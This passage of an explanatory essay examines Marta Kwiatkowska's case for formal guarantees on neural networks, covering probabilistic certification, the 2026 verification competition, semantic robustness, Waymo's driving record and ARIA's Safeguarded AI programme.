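*Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Bayesian networks that classify small images. Each outcome's score was the probability of the most likely wrong class minus the probability of the right one, so −1 is confidently right and +1 is confidently wrong. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the score was −0.999 both on average and in the worst quarter of outcomes. On pictures of clothing, with the same limit, it was −0.19 on average, 0.44 in the worst half and 0.89 in the worst quarter, each within a margin of 0.1. The clothing network was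 confidently wrong in a quarter of outcomes, though someone who saw only the average would think it was usually right.

For the digits, bounding the average over all outcomes took about one second with a margin of 0.1, and four seconds with a margin of 0.05. An earlier method took 25 seconds and gave a much wider bound. The new method is fast because it samples inputs and weights at random and calculates how far the sample's result could be from the true value. Unlike the other proofs, the result is not certain. It holds with 95% or 99% confidence, depending on the number of samples.

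The published tables go no further than the worst quarter of outcomes. For the digits, covering that quarter with a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence takes 38,844 samples, and halving the share of outcomes roughly quadruples the number of samples. If that pattern holds, the worst 5% would need nearly a million samples. That is practical, since it would take about seven minutes at the speeds Zhang and colleagues report.

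Of the three guarantees, this one is closest to the testing that Kwiatkowska calls insufficient, because it also uses a sample. Unlike an ordinary test score, it has a proven margin of error and takes bad outcomes into account. But one carefully chosen image could still fool the network without being in the sample, and even if it were included, it would barely change the average.

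## How far the guarantees reach, and what she asks for besides proof

Every proof in the previous section covered a fairly small network and an exactly defined set of inputs. Many of the AI systems people now use are larger and take inputs that no one can define exactly. Kwiatkowska has conceded much of this, and most of what she asks for besides proof follows from those concessions.

### Scale

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the verifier α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition again and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (mostly weights) to 138 million.

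That total makes verification look easier than it is. Nearly a third of the questions were about sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and only 18 were about the largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16. But the tools have improved a great deal on small networks. One set of 186 questions concerns networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of these questions originally took days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

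Exact verification is likely to struggle with larger networks because, as Kwiatkowska said in Amsterdam in 2025, it is typically NP-complete, which means, roughly, that no known method is fast in every case. Another set of questions in the competition shows why. Each starts as a logic puzzle, a list of conditions on up to 100 yes-or-no variables, which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned into a small ReLU network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody has found a way to do that.

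Language models are transformers, which use more complicated arithmetic than the networks in the worked examples. The competition's main transformer test used two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers cut them down to two and three layers because transformers are so hard to verify, and the classifiers get only about 60% of ordinary test images right. A language model with ten billion parameters would be more than 100,000 times as large.

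Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but verifiers still leave some cases unresolved. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way. The most accurate classified 85.4% of its test images correctly. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the answer would stay correct for 60.3% of the images. It ran out of time on another 14.3%, after 1,000 seconds each. A narrower version of the network was less accurate (83.5%), but α,β-CROWN proved the answer stable for more of the images (66.0%) and left only 6.6% unresolved. The wider network may be just as robust, but too many of its cases were unresolved to tell.

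A proof also depends on the program that produces it. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers while computers run networks on rounded ones, and the two calculations can give different results for an input very close to the decision boundary. The organisers' long-term aim is for each tool to output a proof when it approves a property.

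Kwiatkowska and Zhang conceded in 2023 that certification was still "limited to low-dimensional models" and would need to improve a lot before it could handle realistic object detection. The 2026 competition did include an object detector, but with a much smaller core than the original and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Newcomb (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and also found persistent difficulty with large models, as well as limited real-world validation.

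### Guarantees for language models and agents

Some researchers think formal methods can be applied to the largest models anyway. Gagandeep Singh, of the University of Illinois, challenges the view that these methods are too rigid or too slow for language models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks). *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (Singh, 2026), the abstract of a keynote at a programming-languages conference, describes methods to certify, for example, that a model writes secure code or avoids catastrophic conversations.

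The abstract promises "stronger generalization guarantees" than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Generalising means drawing a conclusion about many cases from a few, so this is probably a statistical guarantee, unlike a proof that covers every input in a region. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 conversations at random from a precisely defined set and finds no dangerous answer. The tester can then say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of the conversations in the set lead to one. The calculation does not depend on the model's size, so it also works for models with billions of parameters. But 0.3% of a million conversations is 3,000, and the result does not apply to conversations outside the set, where an attacker would look.

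Singh's other methods are closer to correct by construction. Some guide a model's output so that it has to satisfy a formal specification. Others produce agents that provably obey stated constraints, such as privacy rules. These guarantees can be much firmer, but they only cover what the specification expresses.

Another option is to verify a small network that screens the inputs to a large one. The two sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition could do this. One is for recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other is for medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, which the small network then classifies. The proof covers every point inside a box drawn around several versions of one sentence. It does not cover the language model, so a new paraphrase may land outside the box, where the guarantee does not apply.

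### Similar numbers and similar meanings

The box around a sentence only approximates the set of sentences with the same meaning, and image verification has the same weakness. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many of its colour values a lot, though a person sees the same scene. Painting over a small part of a speed-limit sign can turn 30 into 80 while leaving most of the picture unchanged. In her Warsaw slides, Kwiatkowska calls the usual pixel distances a "proxy" for similarity and concedes that at least one better measure is difficult to work with.

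The problem is more obvious in language. The same slides include a study of word replacements that change how a network classifies a news story. In a story about Dell leaving the cheap end of China's consumer PC market, the replacements included "U.S." for "China" and "wall" for "market". These are not synonyms, so a test that relies on them can penalise a network for responding to a real difference in meaning.

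Kwiatkowska's group took this further in *The King is Naked* (2022), a paper on what robustness should mean for language. According to Kwiatkowska and Zhang's summary, the group found that models trained to withstand word swaps still failed when the syntax or meaning of a sentence changed. A model might handle many synonyms for "dull" and still take "nobody could call this film dull" for a complaint. The paper argues for semantic robustness, which is based on meaning and covers things like simple negation and sarcasm. The group built a set of sentence templates to test for it.

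In Amsterdam Kwiatkowska again asked for semantic methods instead of methods based on changes to pixels. For images, she and Zhang want guarantees against changes such as moving objects and different lighting. Verifiers can already handle some changes of this kind, within narrow limits. One part of the 2026 competition deals with a camera that moves slightly in a room, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second neural network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks that the classifier recognises all of them. The digit test is much closer to what she wants, but its guarantee is useful only if the generated digits look like the ones people write.

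### Learning a robust network in the first place

All these proofs come after training. Kwiatkowska and Zhang point out that if a network fails, it is not clear how to repair it, and the developer may have to pay to train it again. A training method that is certain to produce a robust network would be better. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Kwiatkowska, Pascale Gourdeau and others studied whether such a method is possible.

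Let c be the correct rule and h the rule that the learner comes up with. The two kinds of error are:

- standard risk: the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x)
- robust risk: the probability that some z within a set distance of x has h(z) ≠ c(z)

As Kwiatkowska stated the result in Amsterdam, no non-trivial concept can be robustly learnt in the "distribution-free" setting, where the guarantee must hold for any distribution of the data. "Non-trivial" means, roughly, that the possible rules agree on some inputs and disagree on others.

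For example, suppose the inputs are pairs of bits, and the correct rule is either "accept if the first bit is 1" or "accept if both bits are 1". If every input in the data is 11, both rules accept it, so no amount of data can distinguish them. An attacker then flips the second bit, making 10, which the first rule accepts and the second rejects. Whatever the learner answers is wrong under one of the rules. Under that rule, the learner's standard risk is 0 and its robust risk is 1.

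If all four pairs are equally likely, the difficulty disappears, because the learner soon sees 10 with its correct label. Similarly, Kwiatkowska's positive result is that a learner can pick up simple concepts robustly and efficiently under certain distributions, such as the uniform one. CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, a report on her European Research Council project, adds that the team had to limit the attacker's power. These results are about strings of bits, and in 2023 she and Zhang described extending them to neural networks as future work.

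It may still be possible to train a robust network under the theorem, but guaranteeing its robustness in advance requires some assumption about the data. On a public road, it is hard to know whether that assumption is true.

### Proof and the record of driverless cars

Kwiatkowska asked in 2018 when to trust a self-driving car, and there is far more driving to judge by now. "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (Fortune, November 2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

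This is the company's own analysis, but the difference is large and was measured over a long distance. It is good evidence that a driverless car can be much safer on average than a human driver. The evidence comes from counting crashes, without any theorem about the car's neural networks, so it weighs against the view that only proof could justify trusting these cars.

A driving record is weaker evidence about rarer events. Even 270 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that a fleet's death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, and the American average is a little over one.

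It is even weaker about unfamiliar situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to the same Fortune article, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars kept running in cities, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

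Nobody was hurt, so the incident does not affect the injury figures. It also shows that cars with the same software can all make the same mistake, a risk that human drivers pose less often.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's error as the total probability of meeting, in use, an input that the network gets wrong. This definition helps to explain why averages miss such cases. If a network misread nine closures in ten, but closures made up only one scene in 100,000, they would add just 0.000009 to its error.

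In the same paper, Bensalem and colleagues object to work like Kwiatkowska's, writing that "existing works cannot actually achieve provable guarantees". One of them, Xiaowei Huang, led the 2016 verification paper he wrote with her. They argue that verification methods cannot cope with large networks, that the real world is too open to specify, and that failures are too easy to find for anyone to hope for a perfect network. They propose statistical guarantees for the learned parts, and a formal method for working out what those imply for the whole system.

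Kwiatkowska is close to this position, since she also asks for probabilistic guarantees. A proof of local robustness would not have kept the cars out of the closure, because nobody had tampered with their cameras' images. An engineer would have needed a specification such as "do not enter a closed road" and, more difficult, some assurance that the car can recognise a closed road. The freeway incident supports her 2018 worry about unfamiliar situations much more than it supports robustness proofs as the remedy.

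### What she asks for besides proof

In both Warsaw and Amsterdam, Kwiatkowska ended by saying that verification was not enough. She also wants, for example, models that indicate when their predictions are uncertain. The Bayesian networks described earlier can do this, but she and Zhang concede that the methods for certifying them do not scale beyond small networks.

She also presented a method that avoids the scaling problem because it doesn't require analysing the network's internals. A robot moving through a crowd uses a trained predictor to predict where each pedestrian will go. A technique called conformal prediction measures how far off earlier predictions were and uses those errors to mark out an area around each new one, large enough to contain the pedestrian with a chosen probability. A filter, or "shield", then blocks any move that is too risky. This gives a statistical guarantee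 about the robot's behaviour as it moves, whatever the size of the predictor.

It is harder to make a system correct by construction when it learns, so her group often restricts the neural network to perception and leaves the decisions to a part that the group can analyse. In one example, a network trained on video estimates whether a pedestrian means to cross the road. An algorithm then works out when the car should speed up or slow down to make a crash as unlikely as possible, even if the pedestrian knows everything about the situation and is trying to cause one. The model includes one car, one pedestrian and the pedestrian's last two positions, so it is much simpler than a busy street, but the algorithm does take the network's mistakes into account.

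Kwiatkowska thinks AI will probably need human involvement in decisions and will act as an assistant. But she also warns that people trust machines too much, and an assistant's mistakes only get caught if the person checks its work. Better explanations might help. She and Zhang describe a method that finds the smallest set of words sufficient to determine a network's decision, with a proof that limited changes to the other words cannot alter it. In the message "Is delighted by the beautiful weather", the word "delighted" was enough to make the network call it positive. This explanation shows a user what the decision depends on and suggests that the network might miss sarcasm.

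She wants all of this to be part of an integrated process of validation and safety assurance. One practical proposal is to build AI systems out of modules, each with a guarantee that holds as long as the guarantees of the modules around it hold. Engineers could then check one module at a time. Most neural networks are still a single block, as she and Zhang admit, so there are usually no separate modules to check.

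### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme with some of the same aims. According to Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, the original plan was to develop a "gatekeeper" AI that would understand the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications in critical physical systems.

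Much of this has changed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme director's thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that AI had progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million into the tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains, and made cybersecurity its first priority.

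ARIA's new plan avoids the scaling problem by verifying what AI produces instead of the trained network, which Kwiatkowska's certification examines. ARIA wants AI agents to write software and other designs together with proofs that they are correct. A small, trusted program then checks the proofs. The AI model's size and how it reached its answer don't matter, because the program checks only the result. Ammann's main precedent is seL4, the core of an operating system, which people verified before AI could help much. It held up when testers attacked it on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

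This works well for software that engineers can check before anyone uses it. It helps less with a network that has to decide within a fraction of a second whether a traffic light is red, the kind of decision Kwiatkowska often returns to in her lectures. ARIA has not abandoned such systems, since Ammann still hopes to cover neural controllers, using certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. For now, though, the two approaches mostly deal with different problems.

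They have more in common on specifications. ARIA plans to write them partly in probabilistic temporal logic, the kind of notation PRISM uses, for example to limit the probability of a harmful outcome. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people's trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, and is funding tools to help people audit both. Kwiatkowska similarly asks for better support for human decision makers. But their stated purposes differ. ARIA's original programme aimed to reduce the risks of advanced AI by building a consensus that powerful systems should only operate through gatekeepers. Kwiatkowska's lectures argue for guarantees on particular high-stakes decisions and do not propose anything of that kind.

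The 2026 competition offers some early support for ARIA's bet that AI can do much of the verification work. Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108 questions, only 56 fewer than the winner. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.
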